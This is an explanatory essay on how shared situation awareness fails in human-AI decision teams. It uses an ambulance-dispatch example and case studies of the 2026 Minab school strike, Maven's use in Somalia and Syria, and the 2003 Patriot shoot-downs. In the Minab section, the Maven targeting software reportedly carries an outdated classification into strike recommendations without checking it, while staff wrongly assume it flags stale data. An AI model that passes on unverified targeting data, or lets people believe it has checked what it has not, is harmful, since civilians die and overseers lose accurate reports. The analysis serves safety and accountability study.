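# How shared situational awareness fails in human-AI decision teams

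## Situation awareness, shared awareness and the decision cycle

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge, during a task, of what is present around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The phrase comes from aviation, where American fighter pilots returning from Korea and Vietnam reportedly used it for the quality that won air combat. In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley gave it the formal definition that most researchers still use. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have since applied the idea to air traffic control, anaesthesia, power stations and emergency services.

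Much of that work concerned people who operate or monitor machines. The problem grows when the machine also contributes to the judgement. A human-AI decision team consists of one or more people and one or more AI or automated systems whose contributions combine into a decision. Each member has part of the relevant information and acts on assumptions about what the others have. If those assumptions are wrong, the team can fail even when every member does its part as intended.

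### Three levels of awareness

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American expert committee's review of research on military teams that include AI, adopts Endsley's definition of situation awareness and its three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what matters within a given time and space, level 2 is comprehending what it means, and level 3 is projecting its state in the near future.

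A woman is driving to catch a nine o'clock train. She sees brake lights ahead, orange cones and a sign with an arrow (level 1). She works out that roadworks are squeezing two lanes into one, so the queue will not clear when a traffic light changes (level 2). She predicts that at this pace she will reach the station at ten past nine and miss her train unless she takes the next exit (level 3).

Deciding to take the exit is different from being aware of the situation. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept of situation awareness and specifically discusses the boundary between awareness and decision. A driver who understands the situation fully may still stay in the queue out of stubbornness, while another who has noticed nothing may turn off to buy petrol and happen to catch her train.

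*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's taxonomy of errors, which groups them by level of situation awareness. At level 1, information may be missing or hard to make out, as when a lorry hides the sign, or the person may fail to monitor it, misread it or forget it. At level 2, she may lack the knowledge to interpret what she sees, apply the wrong knowledge, or rely too heavily on a default. The driver might mistake the queue for the usual school-run traffic, which always clears by a quarter to nine. At level 3, she may project the present trend too far and assume that traffic now moving at walking pace will stay that slow all the way to the station.

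People interpret a situation using mental models, meaning lasting knowledge of how a system, a task or a teammate works. The driver has learned over years how traffic behaves on this road, but her knowledge that the queue is now 400 metres long will be out of date in a minute. Endsley, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), named attention and working memory as the critical limits on what a person can take in and interpret. Mental models help people get round those limits, because a driver who knows the road does not have to study every cone. But she also relies on her model to fill in things she has not looked at.

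### Awareness in a team

Now the driver has a navigation app. It receives speed data from phones in cars ahead that she cannot see, but it has no data on the police officer she can see waving cars away from the exit.

Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which each member knows what his or her own task requires, and shared situation awareness as the degree to which members have the same understanding of what they all need to know. When a driver uses a navigation app, the app doesn't need the name of the friend she is meeting, and she doesn't need the raw phone speeds, but both need correct information about the destination and whether the exit is open. The National Academies committee points out that information doesn't help a team if one member has it but the member who needs it does not. Sending everything to everybody doesn't solve the problem either, because it buries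 the few items that matter.

Read literally, the definition of shared awareness requires team members to hold the same picture, but not a correct one. Two members can therefore fully share a false picture while each lacks what the task requires. This is why the two terms should be kept apart, although Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, report that researchers on human-machine teams use them interchangeably, and the paper does the same.

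Shared mental models are lasting knowledge that team members have in common, such as who does what in an emergency, and they let people coordinate without talking. Common ground, a term from the study of conversation, is what each speaker can assume the other has understood. The committee treats common ground as another name for shared awareness, and notes that some researchers have found it hard to apply and have found few ways to measure it.

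Sensemaking is finding an explanation that fits the available signs, and revising it when new signs do not fit. If traffic stopped again on open road after the driver passed the last cone, she would have to look for a better explanation of the queue. Awareness is the state of knowledge that this process produces. Endsley regards sensemaking as only a small part of how people stay aware, since a driver or a pilot recognises most situations at once and puzzles over only the exceptions.

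### What each member must know

According to the committee, both sides of a human-AI team have to keep track of the outside world, the current goals and plan, how far the work has got, and who is responsible for which part. In older systems the division of labour was fixed, so an operator could learn it once. When responsibility passes between person and machine during the work, their knowledge of who is responsible can go out of date. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this in an extended model of team awareness, which adds clear roles and the freedom to change them.

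Each side also needs a picture of the other. The person has to know what data the AI is working from and how reliable it is in the case at hand, which may differ from its average record. The AI may need information on whether the person is overloaded or has left the desk. Lou and colleagues warn that an AI system's output can create false confidence by being wrong or by accommodating the user's expectations. The user may then understand the road at least as well as before but overestimate the app's reliability.

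The remaining item is awareness of one's own limits. A tired or undertrained person should hand work over, which requires noticing the problem. An AI system needs some estimate of its own performance to attach sensible confidence levels to its output or alert a person to step in. The committee calls this "AI self-awareness" and adds in a footnote that the term implies no form of consciousness. Likewise, a machine's "awareness" here means only the information the system holds and acts on, and does not imply experience.

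Humr and colleagues argue that an autonomous system cannot generate shared awareness with people because it lacks a range of responses as varied as its surroundings, the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and a feedback channel that works like pain and pleasure. Their argument rests on a reading of theory, not on an experiment. Even if they are right, one can still check whether the destination stored in a navigation app is the one the driver has in mind.

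Some object to the word "team." The National Academies committee reports that Ben Shneiderman fears talk of teammates will mislead users about what a machine can do, and that he prefers names like "supertools" that keep the person visibly in control. The committee keeps the word because it conveys interdependence, in which each member takes on part of a joint task and adjusts to what the others do. A soldier relies on a helmet, but the helmet does neither. The committee also rejects the inference that team members have equal authority or responsibility, and reports that researchers generally agree the human should be in charge. Calling a machine a team member therefore means that the decision depends on its contribution, but does not determine who is responsible for the result.

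### The decision cycle

Decisions of this sort have five stages: gather, interpret, decide, act and review. The scheme is adapted mostly from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Pilots came to identify situation awareness with Boyd's first two steps. In the five-stage version, perception belongs mainly to gathering, while comprehension and projection belong to interpreting. Boyd's loop returns to observation after acting. The five-stage version adds a separate review stage because someone in a team has to check whether the action had the intended effect, then send the correction to whichever member supplied the bad information.

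Different team members can carry out different stages of the cycle. On the drive to the station, the app gathers traffic speeds, the driver and the app each interpret the information they have, the app recommends an exit, and the driver decides and turns the wheel. Her phone's speed on the side road then becomes data for the next driver's route. If the side road is jammed, this data serves as the review stage, but it comes too late to help her.

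Two hazards arise when a machine takes over some of these stages. The first is automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves. An alert person can do this in a moment, as when a driver takes an exit because the app displays an arrow, despite a sign that reads "closed".

The out-of-the-loop problem is the gradual loss of awareness and readiness in a person supervising an automated process. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians. They summarise earlier research in which people monitoring an automated system detected its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves. Hou and colleagues expect AI in the ambulance to cause problems at all three levels of situation awareness. A paramedic who leaves the vital signs to a monitoring program may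 miss a subtle change, an opaque output gives her little to interpret, and step-by-step recommendations can replace her own sense of where the patient is heading. These are predictions, because the interviews mostly concerned AI support that was still to come.

### Measuring awareness

The easiest way to measure awareness is to ask people how aware they feel, but this works poorly because people cannot report what they do not know they missed. Judging awareness by results is little better, as the example of the petrol-buying driver above shows. The best-known alternative is the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT). The researcher first works out what each role needs to know, at all three levels, and turns it into questions. While operators work in a simulator, the researcher freezes the simulation at a moment they cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks the questions,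 such as where the other aircraft is, whether it is climbing and whether it will cross the operator's path. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's records.

The interruption could disturb what it measures. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley reported two studies of the method's validity and intrusiveness, and concluded that the questions did not intrude on operators' normal performance. The technique requires a simulator, so in live operations researchers instead ask spoken questions during the work or use observers' ratings.

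Researchers can give the same test to a machine team member. They can read a conventional program's answer from its stored data and can ask a chatbot directly, though the chatbot's reply is weaker evidence than a log of the data its next action depended on.

### Ten probes and four failures

Suppose a researcher uses a simulation to test an ambulance dispatcher together with a program that recommends vehicles and routes. She freezes the simulation and asks both ten probe questions.

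| Result | Probes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6 | The patient's address |
| Only the dispatcher right | 1 | There are two patients, not one |
| Only the program right | 1 | The nearest hospital has stopped admitting |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 2 | The bridge is open; the ambulance will arrive in nine minutes |

Each member answers seven of the ten probes correctly. They give the same answer on eight probes, of which six are correct and two are wrong. A researcher who measured only agreement would give the team 80 per cent, which is higher than either member's individual score of 70 per cent.

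Comparing the dispatcher's answers with the program's exposes the two disagreements, so someone can look up who is right, but it cannot expose the two errors they share. Both list the bridge as open because both rely on a road database that nobody has updated since the river rose. Both also get the arrival time wrong because it depends on whether the bridge is open, so one outdated entry gives each of them two wrong answers.

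Such agreement deserves suspicion. Each member is wrong on three probes in ten. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the probes, or roughly one in ten, and they would not always give the same wrong answer. Here they gave the same wrong answer on two in ten. Ten probes are far too few to prove that the errors have a common source, but with any number of probes, agreement is evidence only to the extent that the members reached their answers separately. On anything taken from the shared database, a matching answer from the dispatcher and the program is about as strong as evidence as an answer from one of them.

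The example contains four different failures.

*Information never reaches the person who needs it.* The program has the message that the hospital has stopped admitting patients, but the dispatcher, who chooses the hospital, has not opened the panel that shows it. This is a failure of team awareness because she needs that information to make her choice. If the probe had been about the battery level of a vehicle's tracking unit, which only the program uses, it would not have mattered that she didn't know.

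*Team members' pictures differ and nobody notices.* The dispatcher heard the caller mention a second patient. The program's record lists only one patient, so it recommends one ambulance, and nothing on the screen shows the discrepancy. Hou and colleagues describe the same problem among people. Crew members perceive the same cues but understand them differently, and find out only when their actions clash. The National Academies committee expects many such mismatches between people and AI, which have different sensors and inputs and will probably interpret them through different models. These differences are also useful, because members with separate sources can correct one another if something reveals the disagreement.

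*Both hold the same false belief.* This is a shared error, as in the bridge example. Only an independent check, one that uses different evidence from the judgement it tests, will find it. Calling a driver who has just come from the river would be an independent check, but having a second program read the same database or the dispatcher study the program's map would not.

*Someone is wrong about who is checking.* All ten probes concern the emergency. If the researcher adds an eleventh about the team, asking who confirms that the roads are open, the dispatcher answers that the program does. But the program's designers assumed that dispatchers would enter closures by hand, and built in no other source. So nobody confirms that the roads are open, and the stale entry remains. A false belief of this kind can last for months without consequence, because nothing tests it until a road closes.

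### The dispute over the concept

Some researchers think Endsley's definition puts awareness in the wrong place. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) locates it in the whole system of people and equipment. On this account, team members can have different awareness of the same scene and still work well together, as long as what they are aware of is compatible and each piece of information gets to wherever the work requires it. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* compares this view with two rivals, a psychological view that puts awareness in people's heads and an engineering view that puts it in the instruments and objects they use. It concludes that the distributed view explains most of what researchers observe.

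A collision at Kerang, in the Australian state of Victoria, shows how a distributed view can change the explanation of an accident. A truck driver drove into the path of a train at a level crossing, and eleven passengers died. He had used the road every week for seven years and had never met a train there. The official investigators found no causal role for the crossing's warning devices or the road layout and concluded that the driver had not responded to the warnings in time. Prosecutors charged him, but a jury acquitted him. Paul Salmon and colleagues, who take the distributed view, re-examined the investigation report and found earlier near-misses that nobody had communicated across the system, a risk assessment that had raised too little concern, and physical features that obscured the approaching train. As in the dispatcher example, information existed but never reached the people who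 needed it, though this time the failure involved several organisations.

The distributed account suits human-AI teams because it counts the information a machine holds as part of the system's awareness, without requiring a theory of the machine's mind. But "the system lost awareness" explains no more than "the driver lost awareness" until the analyst identifies which transfer of information failed.

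The other criticism is that situation awareness is a circular explanation. *Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015), an editorial introducing a journal debate on the subject, traces this criticism to a 2004 article by Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who called the concept a "folk model", a commonsense label that passes for an explanation. For example, an investigator might explain a crew's error by saying they had lost situation awareness, then cite the same error as evidence that they had lost it.

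Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, adds a moral objection. After an accident, anyone can find a fact that the operator missed and call this a loss of awareness. He argues that such a loss is only the difference between what the investigator knows now and what the operator knew then. He reports that 85 per cent of Australian air-safety investigators' reports in 1996 referred to a loss of awareness, and he describes an operator who was criminally prosecuted for one after an accident that killed two people. The concept was being used to convict operators, although it came from a field that had sided with them against badly designed equipment.

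Endsley denies that using the concept means blaming anybody. In Carsten and Vanderhaegen's summary of the debate, she defends it as a distinct and useful construct for diagnosing how to improve a system's design. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), she attributes the criticisms of her model to misreadings of it. But the better reply to the charge of circularity comes from how awareness is measured. Researchers can freeze a simulation and score awareness before anyone knows how the run will end. If those scores predict performance, awareness cannot just be another name for performance.

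Researchers dispute whether awareness predicts performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Endsley of 243 studies. Of those that used objective measures, 89 per cent found that awareness predicted performance, with a mean correlation of .46. At that level, awareness would account for roughly a fifth of the variation in performance (.46 squared is about 0.21). Critics object that the analysis included only positive and statistically significant correlations, which largely predetermines the result. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues found no strong correlation. The 2025 article replies that their study ignored which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. That objection is fair if researchers specify the links beforehand, but choosing them after seeing the results would make the reasoning circular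 again. A positive relation looks likely, but .46 is probably too high.

This criticism applies most strongly to accidents, because nobody paused the task to question the operators and the investigator already knows the outcome. She can instead use evidence from before the outcome: what the screen displayed, when somebody last changed the database entry, and whom the written procedure named as the checker. From this she can try to establish which of the four failures occurred. Someone who examines the logs could disprove a finding that a warning never reached the dispatcher's screen, but not a finding that the dispatcher "lost situation awareness".

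## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the outdated record behind it

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US target records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, although a school had been operating there openly for years. Like the bridge entry in the dispatcher's road database, the record was out of date, and both people and software relied on it.

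The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, from September 2026. It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and said they could share only part of what they knew. The Pentagon has not published the investigation, and it was still withholding the conclusions on 27 November 2026, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a news agency dispatch from the town. Outsiders therefore cannot check the officials' statements against the system logs or the target file. Officials from one office may also have reasons to stress the failures of another.

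The death tolls differ too. Stewart and Zengerle (2026), reporting for Reuters in May, give the Iranian officials' figure of more than 175 children and teachers. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media for 168 children plus 14 teachers, which probably mistakes a total for the number of children. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* repeats the 168 but adds that the Minab prosecutor later counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, identified victims by name, matched them into families, and counted at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. A toll of about 156 is the best supported because the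 lower figures come with more detail.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school building and the base inside a single compound. Amnesty International's analysis, which Livingstone reports, dates the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images suggest that the separating walls and the school's own entrances were complete by 2017. A 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

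At least one American, an intelligence analyst, noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, MIDB, as a 1980s product that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The analyst's remarks are therefore a clear case of information not reaching the person who needs it, because of a known problem.

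The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, and cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If that figure is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, after the walls, the pitch and the markings had appeared, so old imagery alone would not explain the mistake. Reviewers may have looked at a picture of a school and read it as part of a base because the record described it that way. In terms of the three levels of situation awareness, that would be a failure of comprehension as well as perception.

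The US military calls a site like this a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance from intelligence and imagery. According to former military leaders cited in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the site had probably been on a target list that the United States compiled over decades. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. The site would have been removed from the list if anyone had identified the building as a school. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* reports that the preliminary investigation found that Central Command officers generated the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

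In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System, the military's main targeting software, along with other potential targets. The site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

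It then went through the "kill chain", the military's sequence of assessments before a strike. These have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. Albergotti's sources add that human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. An optional procedure called target vetting tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

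### What Maven did and did not do

The Pentagon's Project Maven produced two technologies that are both called Maven. One is a set of computer-vision algorithms that pick out people and vehicles in drone video and other imagery. The other is a platform that combines many data feeds on one screen. Google was the program's first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took its place. The accounts of Minab refer to the platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System.

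Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the platform. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them, down to fuel and munitions. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

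The AI's role in choosing this building is uncertain. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti reports that the military's AI is mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab building was known and stationary. The investigation's officials describe the site as a recommendation that came from Maven, which could mean that a language model ranked it, a simpler rule sorted it, or a planner picked it from a list.

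Human analysts had classified the school as a military site years earlier, and these accounts include no claim that Maven did so. People also approved the strike. Maven quickly carried the old classification into a list of recommendations. According to the officials, it did not check whether the classification was still correct.

A platform of this kind can also make a weak record look stronger than it is. An officer who knows that the software merges 150 inputs might assume that all 150 support a target on the screen. But the classification of any one building may rest on a single entry that the other inputs neither confirm nor contradict.

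### Who was supposed to notice an old record

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir's spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

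This is the same failure as the dispatcher's belief that her program confirms road closures, except that here a contract set out the division of labour. A contract can settle who is liable without changing what an officer believes, and an officer who thinks the software checks for stale records has less reason to check for them herself. The officials have not said how many people believed this or whether any of them handled the Minab file, so the belief is a plausible but unproven contributor to the strike.

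Palantir has since added the missing function. According to a person familiar with the work, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag factors that would disqualify it, and has already caught some anomalies. This suggests the check was technically feasible before the strike. Its value will depend on the data it uses. If every field in the main database described Minab as a naval facility, a program that looked only for contradictions within that database would have found none. It would have needed the analyst's 2019 remarks, newer imagery or a public source. Some targeting experts propose an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

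According to a July CNN report relayed by The New Arab, three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, for the sake of "expediency". They said this led directly to the strike. Their account is hard to reconcile with the one in which staff relied on a flag that never appeared. The alerts may have been in a different system from Maven, or commanders may have dismissed them before the target reached the staff who were counting on Maven. Both accounts come from unnamed people, and nothing published so far resolves the conflict.

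The two accounts call for different remedies. If no warning appeared, someone should build one. If commanders saw warnings and overrode them, they would probably have overridden another alert too. An alert based only on a record's age is also easy to dismiss. Where many entries are ten years old, it will appear beside many targets, most of them still military, and won't distinguish the school from the rest.

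### Why repeated review did not help

Having analysts, lawyers and commanders review a target gives more protection against error when they use different evidence.

Suppose five people review each target, and each catches a mistaken one with probability 0.6. If they use separate evidence and their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss the mistake is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. Now suppose they all read the same record, which contains a sign of the mistake in 60 per cent of cases, and they always spot the sign when it is there. Each reviewer still catches 60 per cent of mistakes, but they all catch the same ones, so all five miss the other 40 per cent.

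Real reviews fall somewhere in between. Let *q* be the probability that the shared record contains no sign of the mistake, in which case no reader can catch it. If there is a sign, suppose each reader independently spots it with probability 0.6/(1 − *q*), which keeps each reader's overall success rate at 0.6. The probability that all five readers miss the mistake is then *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − 0.6/(1 − *q*))⁵.

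| Probability that the record shows no sign of the mistake (*q*) | Each reviewer's overall success rate | Probability that all five miss (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 40% |

An auditor who tested the reviewers one at a time would find them equally good in every row. But once *q* reaches 0.1, the group's failure rate is almost exactly *q*, and adding more readers of the same record could not bring it below *q*. Adding one reviewer with separate evidence and the same success rate of 0.6 would cut the failure rate in the last row from 40 per cent to 16 per cent.

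Even these figures probably overstate how reliable the reviews at Minab were. If the record gave no hint of a school, a reviewer who read nothing else had almost no chance of catching the mistake, let alone a 60 per cent chance. Several steps in the kill chain also check something other than what the building is. A lawyer asks whether it is lawful to strike a naval facility, and a launch crew makes sure the missile goes to the right coordinates. Both can do their jobs perfectly and still share the same error if the description of the building is false.

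The procedure for closer checks had a related weakness because it depended on a reviewer first becoming suspicious. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed an anomaly commonly sent the target for analysis by computer vision, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and find changes. Without an older image for comparison, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target or request the one tool that was good at finding what he had missed. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

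The military had people whose work started from different evidence. After a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. They mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, estimated who might be present and developed less risky ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these units and cut the combined staff of several by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from 10 people to 1.

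Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The investigation's officials blame both the staff cuts and a decision to exclude the team from planning and operations. Such reviews were never compulsory, though they had become routine in recent years. It is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab, but a team that starts by asking which civilians use an area is more likely to find a school than someone reading the target file.

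The scale of the campaign would have strained even the old team. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a civilian-harm review took one hour per target (again, an illustrative figure), reviewing 1,000 targets would take one person 25 working weeks and a team of ten two and a half weeks. The officials say the order for a massive first day left less time to finalise targets. With ten people, Central Command could have reviewed the full list only if it had started well before the final days of February. Otherwise, the team could have reviewed a selection of the targets nearest to homes, clinics and schools. One person could have reviewed only a small selection.

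*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing in Washington told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-supported decisions. Minab is a strong example, though speed does not fully explain it. The people who approved the target could have said no. On most accounts, they lacked evidence that would have given them a reason to, and more time spent on the same file would not have supplied it. Time would have helped if they had used it to get a new picture or to call the analyst.

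### Human error or over-reliance on AI

In March 2026 many critics blamed AI for the strike. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed people instead. They said the staff who build target lists failed to recognise changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti agrees, and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than the current human-led system. He adds that even an internet search could have prevented the strike. Palantir said its software was not at fault.

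The officials from the Pentagon's investigation hold a moderate form of the other view. They told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. They also cited the gaps in the intelligence, the cuts to civilian protection and the haste, and described the strike as the result of many small decisions.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, partly supports each side. He says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also warns against relying too heavily on machine outputs and cutting human review short.

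If someone had corrected the record in 2019, the school would have come off the list and Maven would not have recommended it. If the record had stayed wrong and Maven had not existed, the school would still have been on the list, and reviewers would have read the same false entry. They might have prepared fewer targets and left Minab out, or examined each one for longer, but neither is certain. The outdated record is therefore a better-established cause than over-reliance on Maven, though over-reliance may help explain why nobody caught the error in time.

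Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the error holds only if someone had told it to look for such mistakes. The military already had software that could compare images, and Maven already had access to many kinds of data. The officials also have not published the evidence needed to establish automation bias, such as a log showing that an officer had contrary information and followed Maven's recommendation anyway. They may have such evidence, but until they release it, "overreliance" could mean anything from ignoring a visible warning to assuming, wrongly but understandably, that the software had made a check.

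Whichever reading is right, the armed force that attacks a target has the duty to verify it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every possible step to check what the building was before attacking it, and judged this worse than negligence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In 2003, long before Maven, American forces also killed people in Patriot shoot-downs after mistaken identifications.

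### The investigation and the review stage

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By 11 March the preliminary finding had reached the press, and The Intercept confirmed it with two US officials in *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Pentagon then expanded the inquiry into a fuller investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that Central Command received the findings in April. The stated reason for further delay was the need to examine layers of mistakes going back years.

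Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told members of Congress in May that the investigation was nearly finished. He called it complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That description conflicts with satellite images, which show the school had its own walls and entrances. Whether the neighbouring compound was active affects whether it was a legitimate target, but does not make the school part of the compound. In July, lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September, officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

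The secrecy does operational as well as political harm. The US military normally assesses battle damage in three stages after a strike. For Minab, it completed the first two, which ask basic questions such as whether the missile hit the intended target, within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, use all the available intelligence to establish what happened and how it affected the wider operation. As of early July, nobody had ordered this third stage. One of CNN's sources said it could not run alongside the independent investigation. Others said Central Command had "locked down" what the interviews revealed and let only a few officers see it, although commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used it.

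The review evidently led to some correction, since Palantir changed Maven. But no public evidence shows how many other entries in the target database were equally old, or whether anyone has checked them. The New Arab reported that analysts had been unable to update all the information before the war began. An officer who planned a strike in April or May may have worked from entries with the same defect, without access to the findings that would have given her reason to distrust them.

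### Early use of Maven in Somalia

One accident cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common overall. In *Maven's dawn*, a study that Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, Shabibi (2026) looks for an answer in Somalia. The journalist Katrina Manson had found that the military introduced Maven's algorithms there in December 2017, at the Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. The developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. By then the United States had been running a covert campaign of raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, mainly against the insurgent group Al Shabaab.

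Shabibi examines civilian harm before and after Maven was introduced. He reports that harm increased and that there is no evidence that the AI reduced it. He cannot separate the strikes that used Maven from those that did not, because the number of strikes it assisted remains classified.

Comparing harm before and after December 2017 cannot show that Maven caused the increase. If commanders also struck more often after that date, or under looser rules, or in more crowded places, harm could have risen with or without the algorithms. If the number of strikes grew fast enough, total harm could have risen even while Maven made each strike somewhat safer. The finding still counts against a confident claim that AI targeting had already proved its value in protecting civilians.

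Shabibi also describes one case, from Syria in 2019, in which Maven's role is clearer. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

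If Barakat's account is true, the error in Syria arose differently from the one at Minab, where the team lacked current information about the building. The software in Syria gave current and correct information that a vehicle was there, and the mistake was taking its occupants for a threat. Checking the age of the data would therefore have helped only at Minab. To learn which kind of error is more common, researchers would need the military's records of which strikes used Maven, what it displayed and what the commander concluded from it.

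## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The American and British militaries have released much more about an older set of mistaken attacks. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shoot-downs, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Patriot applied rules its programmers had written, rather than learning from data as many current AI systems do. The full American reports are classified, but the published findings describe in unusual detail what information the software, its operators and the neighbouring units each had.

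### What the crew could approve or stop

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station mounted on a truck. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion, describes two soldiers sitting side by side in the station, each with a radar screen. The tactical control officer, in the right-hand seat, makes the decisions. The assistant on the left uses a joystick to select a target and start identifying it. A battalion command post, the Information and Coordination Central, directs several batteries.

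The computer automatically made the first classification of each track, the radar's record of a moving object, by comparing it with stored criteria such as flight profile. It displayed the result as a symbol, such as one for a ballistic missile or an unknown aircraft. One criterion was whether the object answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly. No reply can mean that the aircraft is an enemy, that its transponder is broken or that the battery lacks the right codes. Operators could press a tab to see the evidence behind a symbol, such as whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft.

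*Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of experience with the system as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the Army Research Laboratory. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fired only if an operator authorised it, whereas in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. Operators could also abort a missile in flight.

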